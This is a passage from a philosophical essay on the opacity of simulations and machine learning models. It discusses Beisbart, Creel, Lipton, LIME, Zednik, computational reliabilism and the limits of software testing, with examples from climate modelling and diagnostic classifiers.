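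For HadCM3, understanding the outcome requires working out how the 0.44 m would change if the modellers used a different formula for clouds, and which formula or initial state would have given 0.32 m. Nobody can solve the model's equations on paper. Working through them step by step is also hopeless, because 110 years contain about 1.9 million half-hour steps, each covering the whole globe. Reasoning about the hardware would be even harder. Scientists therefore know why the outcome arose in the thin sense, but they can't answer the questions that understanding requires, so Beisbart concludes that the simulation is opaque.

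Some scientists define understanding similarly. Jebeile quotes the oceanographer Achim Wirth, who says that we understand a process if we can explain in words how it works and how it reacts to changes in initial conditions or external parameters. He writes that, by this standard, the gap between the laws of physics and the results of a realistic global ocean model is often too big for genuine human understanding.

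Philosophers disagree about what kind of ability understanding involves. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities on lists like Hills's are those we already use in ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical know-how. This hardly affects Beisbart's argument, which requires only that people lack those abilities when they face a large simulation.

Beisbart's case is weaker where he sets aside explanations that mix the levels or lie between them, on the grounds that they would be even more complicated. The glider seems to be a counterexample, because a description in terms of gliders is much simpler than one in terms of cells. A climate scientist can similarly say that the modelled sea rises because water expands as it warms and because land ice melts, and that higher emissions would raise it further. This explanation gives the right direction of change, though she would need a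 computer to tell whether the rise is 0.44 m or 0.32 m. In a later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026), Beisbart himself counts the lack of informative higher-level descriptions as one cause of opacity in machine learning. Scientists have some descriptions of this kind for the climate, so HadCM3 seems less opaque than his 2021 argument implies.

### Running the program again

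Climate scientists can change the program and run it again instead of working out altered cases in their heads, but Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. He cites a 2011 measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours per simulated month on the main core of one processor. At that rate, one altered run from 1990 to 2100 would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days.

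This answer depends too much on computing speed. A larger machine would cut the 220 days drastically, and if a run took one second, the scientist could find out almost at once what any change would do. It would be odd if running HadCM3 on a faster computer made it transparent.

Beisbart has better evidence in a 2007 study by the climate scientist Matthew Collins and colleagues. They changed several values in their model, including one that governs how substances spread through the ocean, and ran it again. Global temperature and the ocean's uptake of heat changed only slightly. They end by saying that the next stage is "to understand why the simulations show only small changes". They had therefore found out what would happen in the altered cases without knowing why. Hills asks that a person infer the altered outcome from the altered circumstances, and reading the outcome off a new run doesn't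 give a scientist that ability.

One might also treat a scientist and her computer as a single agent that understands. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, describe modelling as extended cognition, or thought that takes place partly outside the head. Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean for such a combined agent. However, Collins and his colleagues reported that they had yet to reach understanding, even though they had their computers.

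### Why climate models are hard to take apart

If a simulation is too complicated to understand as a whole, scientists might try to understand its parts one by one. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this mostly fails for climate models. In their terms, scientists have analytic understanding of a model if they can say how its results come from the interaction of its components. The components of a climate model constantly influence one another. If the simulated rain over India is wrong, the fault could lie in the clouds, in an ocean that is too cool and so supplies too little moisture, or in winds that the ocean's temperature has already distorted. Observations therefore test the model as a whole, which philosophers call holism, and scientists cannot easily attribute its successes or failures to one module.

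Kludges, which work but have no theoretical basis, make the problem worse, because one can lead to another. Suppose the clouds in a climate model reflect too little sunlight, so that each square metre of the simulated surface receives 3 watts too much and the model runs too warm. Nobody has time to rebuild the cloud module, so a modeller makes the sea ice too bright, until the average temperature is right again. Ten years later, another team corrects the clouds. The model now runs too cold, and the correction looks like a mistake. If the modeller has left and nobody recorded the change, the easiest solution is a second kludge to offset the first.

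Jebeile describes the same process using Lenhard and Winsberg's term "entrenchment". Different people made the design choices in a climate model at different times, and the record of those choices is no longer available, so today's scientists cannot always justify them. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the erosion of modularity*, argues that this isn't simply carelessness, because modellers need parametrisations, have to tune them, and cannot entirely avoid kludges. All three practices weaken the boundaries between modules. Lenhard and Winsberg also expect different climate models to keep producing different forecasts, and they doubt that further research will make them agree.

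Later versions of a model can sometimes do without earlier kludges, though. Many coupled climate models of the 1990s drifted away from a realistic climate unless their developers added flux adjustments, which are artificial flows of heat and fresh water between the ocean and the atmosphere. HadCM3 ran without these adjustments, which its predecessor had needed.

Scientists also trace errors more often than the argument would suggest, a point O'Loughlin (2023) makes against Lenhard and Winsberg in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. He suggests that climate scientists may have tacit knowledge of how their models behave, and he recommends that they compile a repertoire of known errors to consult. *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, a paper on what machine learning can learn from climate modelling, adds that researchers can sometimes explain a model's bias by pointing to a particular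 parametrisation. These successes would be hard to explain if analytic understanding were impossible.

But such explanations are hard to find. An important measure of a climate model is its equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming it predicts if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Several models in the latest international comparison gave values outside the consensus range, and *Fixing high ECS models*, a conference paper on these cases, calls it "no easy task" to understand why. It seems that scientists can sometimes trace a climate model's failure to one component, but cannot count on being able to do so.

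Someone who traces a wrong outcome to its source infers a difference in the setup from a difference in the outcome, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Climate scientists therefore have some of the ability that Beisbart says is hard to acquire. If O'Loughlin is right that much of their knowledge is tacit, they may find it harder to put the explanation into words, another ability on the list.

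### Understanding through control

Lenhard accepts that simulation models are opaque, but holds that scientists can still understand them in some sense. *Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard 2005) begins with a simulation from 1990, in which the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues brought a nickel tip close to a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the researchers withdrew it, a gold wire a few atoms thick formed between the tip and the sheet. The wire amazed them, even though the simulation rested on well-known physical laws. Some years later, experiments with an atomic force microscope confirmed that such a wire forms.

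In a second study, Landman simulated a lubricant in an extremely narrow gap between two sliding surfaces. The lubricant's long molecules formed layers and behaved more like a soft solid than a liquid, which increased friction. When the researchers made the width of the gap oscillate slightly, the layers broke up and the friction fell.

Lenhard compares these cases with the physicist Paul Dirac's standard for understanding, which his fellow physicist Richard Feynman quoted with approval. Dirac said he understood an equation if he could figure out the character of its solution "without actually solving it". Nobody could have done that for the gold wire. Lenhard thinks the laws are too hard to solve for such complicated situations, and he calls this a complexity barrier. Scientists can get around the barrier by varying a simulation and watching what happens, until they have a feeling for how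 it behaves and can control it. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding. Medical researchers do something similar when they learn from experiments on animals whose bodies they only partly understand. Stuart has more recently argued, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, that this kind of understanding consists of skills, which people can learn and have some control over.

Beisbart agrees that such experience helps, but replies that it takes many runs to acquire and mostly supports rough predictions, such as that rainfall will increase, when scientists often want to know by how much. He adds that needing long practice is a sign that the simulation was opaque at the start. This is a good answer given his definition, which bases opacity on how hard it is to gain understanding, even if some people may eventually gain it.

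Landman's gold wire is a better example of control without insight than his lubricant, however. The gold wire simulation showed him a surprising event but left it unclear how the laws led to it. With the lubricant, he could also explain that friction fell because disordered layers resist sliding less than ordered ones. This simple explanation, at a level well above the individual atoms, lets him infer that anything else that disturbs the layers should reduce friction too. By repeatedly manipulating the simulation, he gained some of the understanding that Hills describes.

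He could see the layers because his group turned the numbers into coloured images. Jebeile thinks such images are one of the best remedies. A user who traces an outcome back through the program finds what she calls explanatory noise, details that the calculation needs but that explain nothing, such as the conditions that end a loop. A well-made image can leave these out and show the relevant features in vivid colours. Her example is water flowing past a cylinder, where graphs and images help a user explain why whirls form once the flow reaches a certain speed.

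But a picture can also convince people that they understand when they don't. Kuorikoski (2009), in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, criticizes philosophers for confusing the feeling of understanding with understanding itself, and asks for explicit criteria of what is relevant to an explanation. Hills's questions about altered cases can test whether someone understands. If Landman had only admired the images, he could not have said what would reduce the friction.

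Another remedy is to build a simpler model of the simulation and study that. Jebeile says that economists do this, but that there is usually no simpler model for turbulent flows, stock markets and other complex systems. *The strategy of model building in climate science*, however, recommends that climate scientists use simple, highly idealised models alongside the realistic ones, which it describes as incomprehensible to the people who build them. A simple model can suggest why a realistic one behaves as it does, but researchers still have to show that both behave that way for the same reason.

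### Too broad, or too dependent on human ability?

Beisbart regards it as an advantage that his account applies to every scientific method, including machine learning and particle accelerators. However, it doesn't distinguish between difficulty caused by the program and difficulty caused by the subject. Turbulent water is hard to predict however clearly programmers write the simulation. An undocumented program may also be hard to understand, but its programmers could have prevented that. Both count as opaque to the extent that people struggle to understand the outcome, although better documentation would help mainly with the second.

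He could reply that he wanted to measure the difficulty, and that its causes are a separate question. He criticises Durán and Formanek for building a single cause into their definition. In his 2026 chapter, he says that "opacity" could be an umbrella term for several difficulties or the name of one specific problem that helps to explain them. The umbrella term seems adequate for saying that something is wrong, but someone who wants to fix it will need to know the cause.

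His account also depends on what human beings happen to find difficult. Alvarado objects to explaining all opacity by the limits of the agent, and Boge and Grünke, in *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, distinguish fundamental opacity from contingent kinds that people might overcome. Beisbart notes that their definition of the fundamental kind covers agents in general, not one particular person. For his purpose, though, the reference to human beings seems right, because a scientist who has to find a bug in HadCM3 is not helped by the fact that a more intelligent being could see it at once.

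A bigger problem is that Beisbart's average scientists know the model and the details of its implementation. A general circulation model of the climate can have several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*), and the people who run it often didn't write it. Even the developers may not know why some of those lines are there when nobody recorded the kludges. Beisbart's standard therefore leaves out some of the difficulty that working climate scientists face.

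## The view that partial transparency is possible and often enough

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency and thinks each is worth having even when the others are out of reach. A climate scientist who can't explain why the sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 m may still know which equations the model solves, how its sea ice code works, or what starting data went into last week's run. Creel rejects Humphreys's advice to stop insisting on transparency, because scientists, programmers and the public all want it and she thinks they are right to. To explain an outcome by its mechanism, people have to know the parts and how they affect one another. They also need to find artifacts, by which she means behaviour that a program's designers neither expected nor wanted. Scientists often can't check a result by calculating it another way, so they may have to look for artifacts in the program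 itself.

### Functional, structural and run transparency

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel drew on the levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr had proposed for perception.

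Someone has functional transparency about the coffee simulation if she knows that the program moves the temperature a fixed fraction of the way towards room temperature at every step. She has structural transparency if she knows how the code does this, for instance how it stores the temperature and when it stops. She has run transparency if she knows that the program ran on a particular laptop on Tuesday, and that somebody entered a starting temperature of 8°C instead of 80°C.

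Creel argues that people can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Functional transparency without structural transparency is common. A programmer who uses a ready-made Python function for integration knows which calculation she wants, but she has probably never read the function's code. If the function handles her type of data in a way she didn't expect, it may still return a number, and she won't find the mistake by rereading her own program.

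The opposite case, structural transparency without functional transparency, is harder to establish. In Creel's example, a patient person can follow an image through every neuron of a small neural network and predict how the network will classify it, without knowing why that classification succeeds or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that this person lacks functional transparency. But she also says that structural transparency requires understanding how the code brings about the result, which takes more than reading the code, and by that standard the person lacks structural transparency too.

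Genetic programming is a better example. A computer starts with many small programs, keeps those that perform best, randomly changes them and swaps parts between them, and repeats this many times. The final program is ordinary code. A programmer could work out what each part does and how the parts fit together, and still be unable to state the general rule that the whole program follows. Humphreys had expected that people who broke a model into acceptable steps would also come to know its algorithm. Creel replies that anyone can break any program into steps, line by line, and that this often reveals very little about the algorithm, especially when the program contains many kludges.

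### Three faults and how to find them

The Dark Energy Survey maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, describe how its scientists built two independent versions of the software that predicts what the maps should show. One version used a standard cosmology package called CAMB, and the other used CLASS. Both implemented the same theory, so their predictions should have agreed. The scientists compared intermediate results, such as distances and growth factors, and varied 27 parameters one at a time. In the first rounds they found coding errors. In later rounds they had to check finer details, such as the accuracy of the numerical integration, until the remaining disagreement was negligible compared with the statistical uncertainty of the data.

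For Creel, this case shows the value of structural transparency, since the scientists knew the theory all along and the errors were in the code. She adds that cosmologists had been unaware of the integration errors until someone compared CLASS and CAMB. But the passage she quotes doesn't place the errors in either package, and they may have been in the code that the survey's scientists wrote around the packages. Noticing that two programs disagree also requires no transparency, though the scientists needed it afterwards to find the source of the disagreement.

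This kind of comparison also can't reveal a mistake that both programs share. According to Krause and colleagues, CAMB and CLASS used the same fitted formula, with the same calibration, in part of their calculation of how matter clusters. If that formula had been wrong, both predictions would have been wrong in the same way.

Some faults can't be found by studying the code. Some telescopes hang from high-altitude balloons to measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that altitude, powerful cosmic rays can flip bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer stores its data. If a computer stores the number 5 as 00000101 and a cosmic ray flips the first digit, the number becomes 133. The algorithm and the code would still be correct, so finding the error would require knowing about the hardware and the stored data in that particular run. Creel therefore uses the case to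 illustrate run transparency. Balloon experiments use special circuits that are less vulnerable to such flips and can detect and repair them.

Her other example of run transparency is the risk scores that some American courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, often based partly on the number of previous arrests. Suppose two men have each committed ten offences, but police make an arrest for 30% of offences in one man's neighbourhood and 10% in the other's. On average, the first man will have three arrests on his record and the second only one. A program that counts arrests will rate the first man as the greater risk, although both have offended equally often. In the United States the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, so counting arrests introduces a racial bias into the scores.

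This example fits the category less well, because a complete log of the run would show that the first man had three arrests but not that police patrol his street more heavily. Creel says people need to know how the data were collected, which goes well beyond the run. It would be clearer to treat the history of the data as a fourth thing to know, and she allows for further such divisions.

### Why following one path is not enough

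People can follow many programs for a single input, which might seem an easy way to gain transparency. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can do this in a "reasonable time". He admits that this standard is subjective, but thinks human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no type of model is inherently transparent, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

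A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of questions, each of which depends on the previous answer. Suppose that a lender's tree asks every applicant 20 yes-or-no questions. A person can follow one application in a few minutes. But a full tree of this depth contains

2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575

questions, so she has seen about 0.002% of them. She knows exactly why this applicant was refused, and has no idea whether some other branch asks about place of birth.

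Lipton saw the problem and suggested that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. Creel thinks the standard should be structural transparency, by which she means a map of the program that shows its parts and how they interact. She considers requiring instead that a person be able to follow every path, but the person would need such a map to know that they had followed them all.

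Researchers still rely on simulatability when they want models that people can follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. A tree with at most four questions per case has at most 15 in total, and a person can read all of it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set procedure for measuring simulatability, and uses multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output.

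Lipton distinguishes two further properties. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and it is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. As with Creel's kinds of transparency, a model can have one of Lipton's kinds without another. For example, anyone can calculate 3a + 5b, but if nobody knows what a and b stand for, the formula is simulatable without being decomposable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, therefore seems wrong to arrange the three properties as levels, so that a simulatable model always has the other two.

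### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) partially explains a trained model without examining its internal workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs that closely resemble one another.

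Suppose that a diagnostic model gives a patient with a fever and a headache a 90% probability of flu. The numbers here are invented. LIME explains the prediction in four steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the patient's record, for example by removing the fever, the headache or both.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
3. It fits a simple formula to these outputs, normally giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
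4. It presents the factors with the largest coefficients as the reasons for the prediction.

If all four records count equally, the best-fitting formula is

probability of flu ≈ 0.15 + 0.50 × fever + 0.20 × headache

where each symptom counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Fever | Headache | Model's output | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| yes | no | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.35 |
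| no | no | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The doctor learns that the fever mattered most and the headache somewhat less. The formula is never off by more than 0.05, but it doesn't show that a headache raises the model's output by 0.30 in patients with a fever and by only 0.10 in patients without one.

The explanation also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. If LIME ignored the last record as too unlike the patient, the formula would become 0.60 × fever + 0.30 × headache. It would match the other three records exactly, but the weight of the headache would rise by half, and a healthy person's predicted chance of flu would fall from 20% to zero.

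Real records contain far more than two facts, so LIME tries only a random sample of the possible changes. As a result, two explanations of the same prediction can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty this sampling introduces, and that uncertain explanations also raise doubts about the model they are meant to explain.

Creel classifies LIME as a source of functional transparency, although only for one decision at a time. She grants that the diagnostic model never builds a short formula like LIME's, and she calls the result an "ersatz explanation". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, also uses Marr's levels but places LIME at a different one. He thinks it helps answer questions about what a system does and why, and he separately discusses how the system does it.

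Zednik's classification seems more accurate. LIME would give the same explanation for two models with different algorithms if they gave the same outputs for the same altered records. It therefore describes how a model behaves near one input, whereas functional transparency, as Creel defines it, is knowledge of the algorithm. The description is still useful because it lets the doctor estimate what the model's output would have been without the fever, one of the abilities that Hills requires for understanding.

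Partial transparency can also expose faults that ordinary testing misses. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 92.4% of the test messages. LIME's explanations revealed that it was relying on a quirk of the dataset, so it would not have been able to tell such texts apart elsewhere. The test could not reveal this because the test messages had the same quirk. People could recognize the fault without knowing how the classifier's 500 decision trees worked.

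### Who is asking, and for what purpose

The doctor in the flu example and the engineer who maintains the diagnostic model need to know different things. Zednik bases his account on this difference. He starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and argues that the epistemically relevant elements of a process depend on the agent's role.

His example is a program that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. A bank teller who enters the data needs to know what the program takes in and puts out, such as whether to type the year of birth first or last. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An applicant who is refused wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, and a regulator wants to know whether the program treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. To fix the program efficiently, the engineers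 have to know how it gets from input to output. Some people also need to know where the processing happens, since countries have different laws about personal data.

Zednik concludes that there are many black box problems rather than one, and that people can often solve theirs without looking inside the program. He illustrates this with a well-known story, probably untrue, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. An officer deciding whether to fire would want to know this, and a picture highlighting the clouds would be enough to show him, while the values of the network's weights would not help.

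In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif agrees that transparency depends on an agent's knowledge and interests, and adds that in many cases there is no universal standard of relevance. He emphasises that scientists build models to gain access to some phenomenon, and that they accept opacity in the parts that don't affect how the model represents it. A computer can use the same operations to model very different things, so knowing the algorithm isn't enough to know what the model represents. The coffee rule, for instance, would work equally well for a capacitor losing its charge. Someone could have all three of Creel's kinds of transparency for that program and still not know whether its numbers stood for degrees or volts.

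### Can a partial account mislead?

Zednik warns that simple approximations such as LIME's always risk misrepresenting the system. Lipton worries more specifically that people will choose explanations because they sound convincing. He compares this to university admissions, where officials have cited applicants' "leadership" or "originality" to explain their decisions. According to several journalists and social scientists, these terms often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A lender could likewise tell every rejected applicant that her income was too low. This might be true in each case and still conceal that the program also counted her place of birth against her.

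Even an accurate account of a model can mislead people about the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put these patients in danger. A doctor who saw "asthma lowers the risk" in a list of reasons for the prediction might have caught the problem, but a reader without medical training might have believed that asthma protects patients.

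Neither case justifies demanding complete transparency, which nobody can have for a large program. Both suggest a more modest test, that an account is good enough for a task if it would have looked different had there been a fault that matters for that task. The newsgroup explanations pass because a sound classifier would have relied on different words. The lender's statement about income fails as a check for discrimination because it would read the same whether or not the program used place of birth. The statement may still be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether to try again after a pay rise.

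Someone still has to decide which faults matter. Creel describes how Google researchers produced images showing the features an image-recognition network associated with dumbbells, which included the arms lifting them. The researchers treated the arms as a mistake to correct, but Creel points out that dumbbells are made to be lifted, so one could also regard the arm as part of the concept. She concludes that calling something an artifact is partly a normative decision. The researchers were free to make that decision because little depended on it, but a lender making the same sort of decision about its own program has an interest in finding no fault.

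Zednik's framework gives the applicant little protection here. He thinks European data protection law may entitle her to know which factors led to the refusal, but not how the program represented or combined them, because he regards these details as the company's property. She then couldn't check whether the list of factors was complete. Lipton argues that a useful explanation has to make claims that could turn out to be false and give people a way to contest them. For very technical cases, Zednik suggests relying on experts, who could testify in court about a program the applicant can't understand herself. This could work if the expert has access to the program and its data, and the lender doesn't choose what the expert examines.

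## The view that trust requires reliability rather than transparency

People trust a pocket calculator without knowing how its circuits multiply, because calculators almost always give the right answer. Computational reliabilism applies the same reasoning to simulations and trained models. On this view, a scientist is justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it, even when nobody can follow the process. Durán and Formanek developed the view in 2018 as an answer to Humphreys. They agreed that no human can check every step of a large simulation, but argued that scientists can still have good grounds for believing its results.

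### From Goldman's espresso machine to computer simulations

Computational reliabilism is a version of process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. For Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a dog in front of her is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she can't explain how her visual system works. A reliable process may sometimes fail. A single success doesn't make a process reliable, since an unreliable process can be right by luck.

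Goldman compared a reliable process for forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, the same machine will probably make a good cup tomorrow, but if a bad machine made today's cup by luck, there is little reason to expect another. Durán and Formanek argue that a reliable simulation gives scientists the same kind of assurance about its next results.

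Goldman required only that the process be reliable, not that the believer know it is. Durán and Formanek think reliability alone isn't enough in science, because otherwise it would be difficult to explain why scientists work so hard to test their simulations. They add that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking the procedure itself is reliable. Under Goldman's simple theory, belief in the results of an extremely accurate climate model would be justified even if nobody had ever tested the model. Durán and Formanek would still want a reason to trust it.

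This extra demand threatens a regress. Schelling's segregation model, for example, needs a random starting arrangement of squares, usually produced by a number generator. Researchers can trust the results only if the generator is reliable, and testing the generator requires further mathematics and software. Durán and Formanek describe this as a chain of reliable processes and admit that they can't say where it ends. Laboratory scientists face a similar regress because they must calibrate their instruments with other instruments.

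### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. In robustness analysis, which they take from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, researchers compare different models of the same thing. If the models agree on a result, the researchers look for the shared structure that produces it.

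Marco Ajelli and his colleagues, for example, simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two programs. One followed individual people through a realistic network of contacts. The other divided the population into regions connected by travel, with people mixing evenly within each region. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both simulations, but 5% to 10% more of the population was infected in the second, which the researchers attributed to the even mixing. The close match in timing is evidence that the predicted peak didn't come from a peculiarity of either program. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those conditions would have affected both.

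The history of earlier implementations matters because programmers reuse methods that worked and drop those that failed. A team simulating a network might build one prototype with the computers in a ring and another with them in a star, then compare how they perform. If the ring does badly, later teams can learn from that without repeating the experiment.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and they rank verification and validation well above it. Yet they also say that climate scientists have to rely largely on expertise, because they have too little data for thorough validation. Their theory therefore depends on a weak source where simulations are hardest to test. Experts often accept results partly because the results fall within the range they expected, and by that standard they might have dismissed Landman's gold wire.

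In 2021 Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied the view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argued that doctors can be justified in believing the output of an opaque program if the program is reliable, but that a justified belief is not enough to justify a treatment. A doctor may have excellent reason to believe that an operation would add a year to a patient's life, but still needs to find out whether the patient wants to spend part of that year recovering from it.

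### Reliability indicators

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and replaces the four sources with a broader scheme of reliability indicators, which are methods, measurements, skills and research practices that give people reason to regard a program as reliable. He considers a program reliable if it would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good track record is not enough.

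Durán thinks that people come to trust programs in much the same way as they come to trust a microscope. A microscope's makers used the laws of optics to design and calibrate it, its users know how to handle it, and other scientists can judge what the users claim to have seen. He sorts the indicators of a program's reliability into technical performance, scientific practice and the social construction of reliability.

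Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and code quality. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to catch software faults. People could find these warning signs without tracing the program's calculations.

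Indicators of scientific practice show whether the program draws on established concepts and theories. BenevolentAI, a system for finding new uses for drugs, combines research papers and biomedical data into a graph of how diseases, genes and drugs are related. Researchers used it early in the COVID-19 pandemic to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. According to the graph, baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a second program that proposes the same drug purely from patterns in data, and thinks researchers would have less reason to believe its proposal.

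The social construction of reliability is the process by which scientists debate, replicate and accept or reject a program's outputs. After baricitinib was proposed, other doctors warned that it could weaken the body's defences against further viruses, a particular danger for people with immune deficiencies. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and laboratory tests of the drug continued.

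The example also shows that the program may contribute little to the final justification. If a clinical trial shows that baricitinib helps patients, doctors have a reason to prescribe it no matter how anyone first thought of it. Durán similarly says that his imagined program's proposal would become credible only after trials and comparison with existing knowledge. The reliability of BenevolentAI matters earlier, when researchers have to decide which of many candidate drugs deserve a trial.

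A system can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, although journalists reported that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. The old version of AIFS had a similar problem when its input data changed.

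### A face classifier with excellent scores

Durán uses a network for recognising criminals by their faces to contrast reliability indicators with transparency. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who were convicted or wanted. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, and Durán takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. The score actually means that, given a random photograph from each group, the network would rate the convicted or wanted person as the more likely criminal about 95% of the time.

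Wu and Zhang then retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, though not necessarily one related to crime. People may, for instance, smile more in a photograph they have chosen themselves than in one taken by the police.

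Durán concludes that the network's outputs don't justify believing that anyone is a criminal. The program had good technical indicators, but it included no theory of crime and no findings from psychology or sociology. He adds that transparency would not have helped, because Wu and Zhang could point to the functions that produced the high accuracy and still not be justified in that belief.

That last step is unconvincing. Wu and Zhang calculated their score from the network's outputs and the known labels, without looking inside it, and Durán himself lists accuracy as a technical indicator. An image showing which part of the face the network relied on might well have exposed the fault, much as LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that supporters of such methods could make this argument. The case shows that high accuracy isn't enough, but it isn't a reason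 to prefer reliability indicators to partial transparency, and Durán says he doesn't intend it as one.

Durán had to know something about the program's design to know that no theory of crime went into it. His indicators of scientific practice therefore require some of what Creel calls functional transparency. He could reply, correctly, that knowing how people designed a program is much easier than tracing how it reached a particular output. So his view conflicts far more with a demand for complete transparency than with Creel's defence of partial transparency.

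Durán also admits that he can't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. The face classifier is an easy case because it fails badly on everything except its scores. AIFS is a harder case because its forecasts are very accurate, but it learned to make them from data and doesn't solve the equations of the atmosphere. Durán thinks that mere data analysis is unlikely to deserve scientific credit, however accurate it is, but he makes an exception where experts can judge the outputs against established knowledge. Forecasters can do this every day by comparing AIFS's forecasts with the actual weather, but users of a model that predicts the climate of 2100 can't make that comparison.

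### Entitlement and Burge's transparent conveyor

Some philosophers think that scientists can rely on computers without first collecting evidence of reliability. They draw on Tyler Burge, who distinguished a justification, which a person can state, from an entitlement, which she may have without being able to defend it. If a stranger tells her that the station is on the left, she is entitled to believe him without first studying the honesty of strangers, unless she has a reason for doubt. A mathematician is likewise entitled to rely on her memory of the earlier lines of a long proof.

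Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended this idea to computer simulations in 2014, and Beisbart explored a related position in 2017. On the entitlement view, we may rely on a computation much as we rely on testimony. This view differs from computational reliabilism mainly in where the burden of proof lies. Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to trust a simulation, while a defender of entitlement asks whether there are reasons to distrust it.

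Entitlement is most plausible for a source that passes on content without altering it or adding to it, which Burge's critics and followers call a "transparent conveyor". Memory is one when the mathematician recalls the earlier line just as she wrote it. This use of "transparent" is close to the engineers' use, since the user of a good conveyor need not notice it.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado denied in 2019 that simulations are "transparent conveyors", which pass on content without changing it. The coffee-cooling program, for example, calculates in one-minute steps, which add an error of half a degree that isn't in the equation. A climate model also adds cloud formulas and makeshift fixes. Symons and Alvarado argued that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, and that science has stricter standards than everyday conversation.

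A defender of entitlement can answer that people may lose an entitlement when they learn of a reason for doubt. Modellers know that discretisation causes errors, so they have such a reason until tests remove it. But then they need almost the same tests that Durán and Formanek recommend. Entitlement seems better suited to someone who reads a published result and can't repeat the tests, because she relies mostly on the scientists' testimony.

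### Software errors and 10^30 paths

A second line of criticism concerns whether tests can establish the reliability of software at all. Symons and Jack Horner pointed out in 2014 that even a modest program has too many possible paths for anyone to test. If a program contains 100 yes-or-no branches and any combination of choices can occur, the number of paths is

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

At a billion tests a second, going through them all would take about 40 trillion years.

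Engineers who can't test everything normally test a sample. If 3,000 light bulbs chosen at random from a large batch all work, the engineers can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 is faulty. Symons and Horner argue that this reasoning does not work for software. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a tiny change in a program's input may make it run a branch of code that no test has reached, where a single wrong character can ruin the result.

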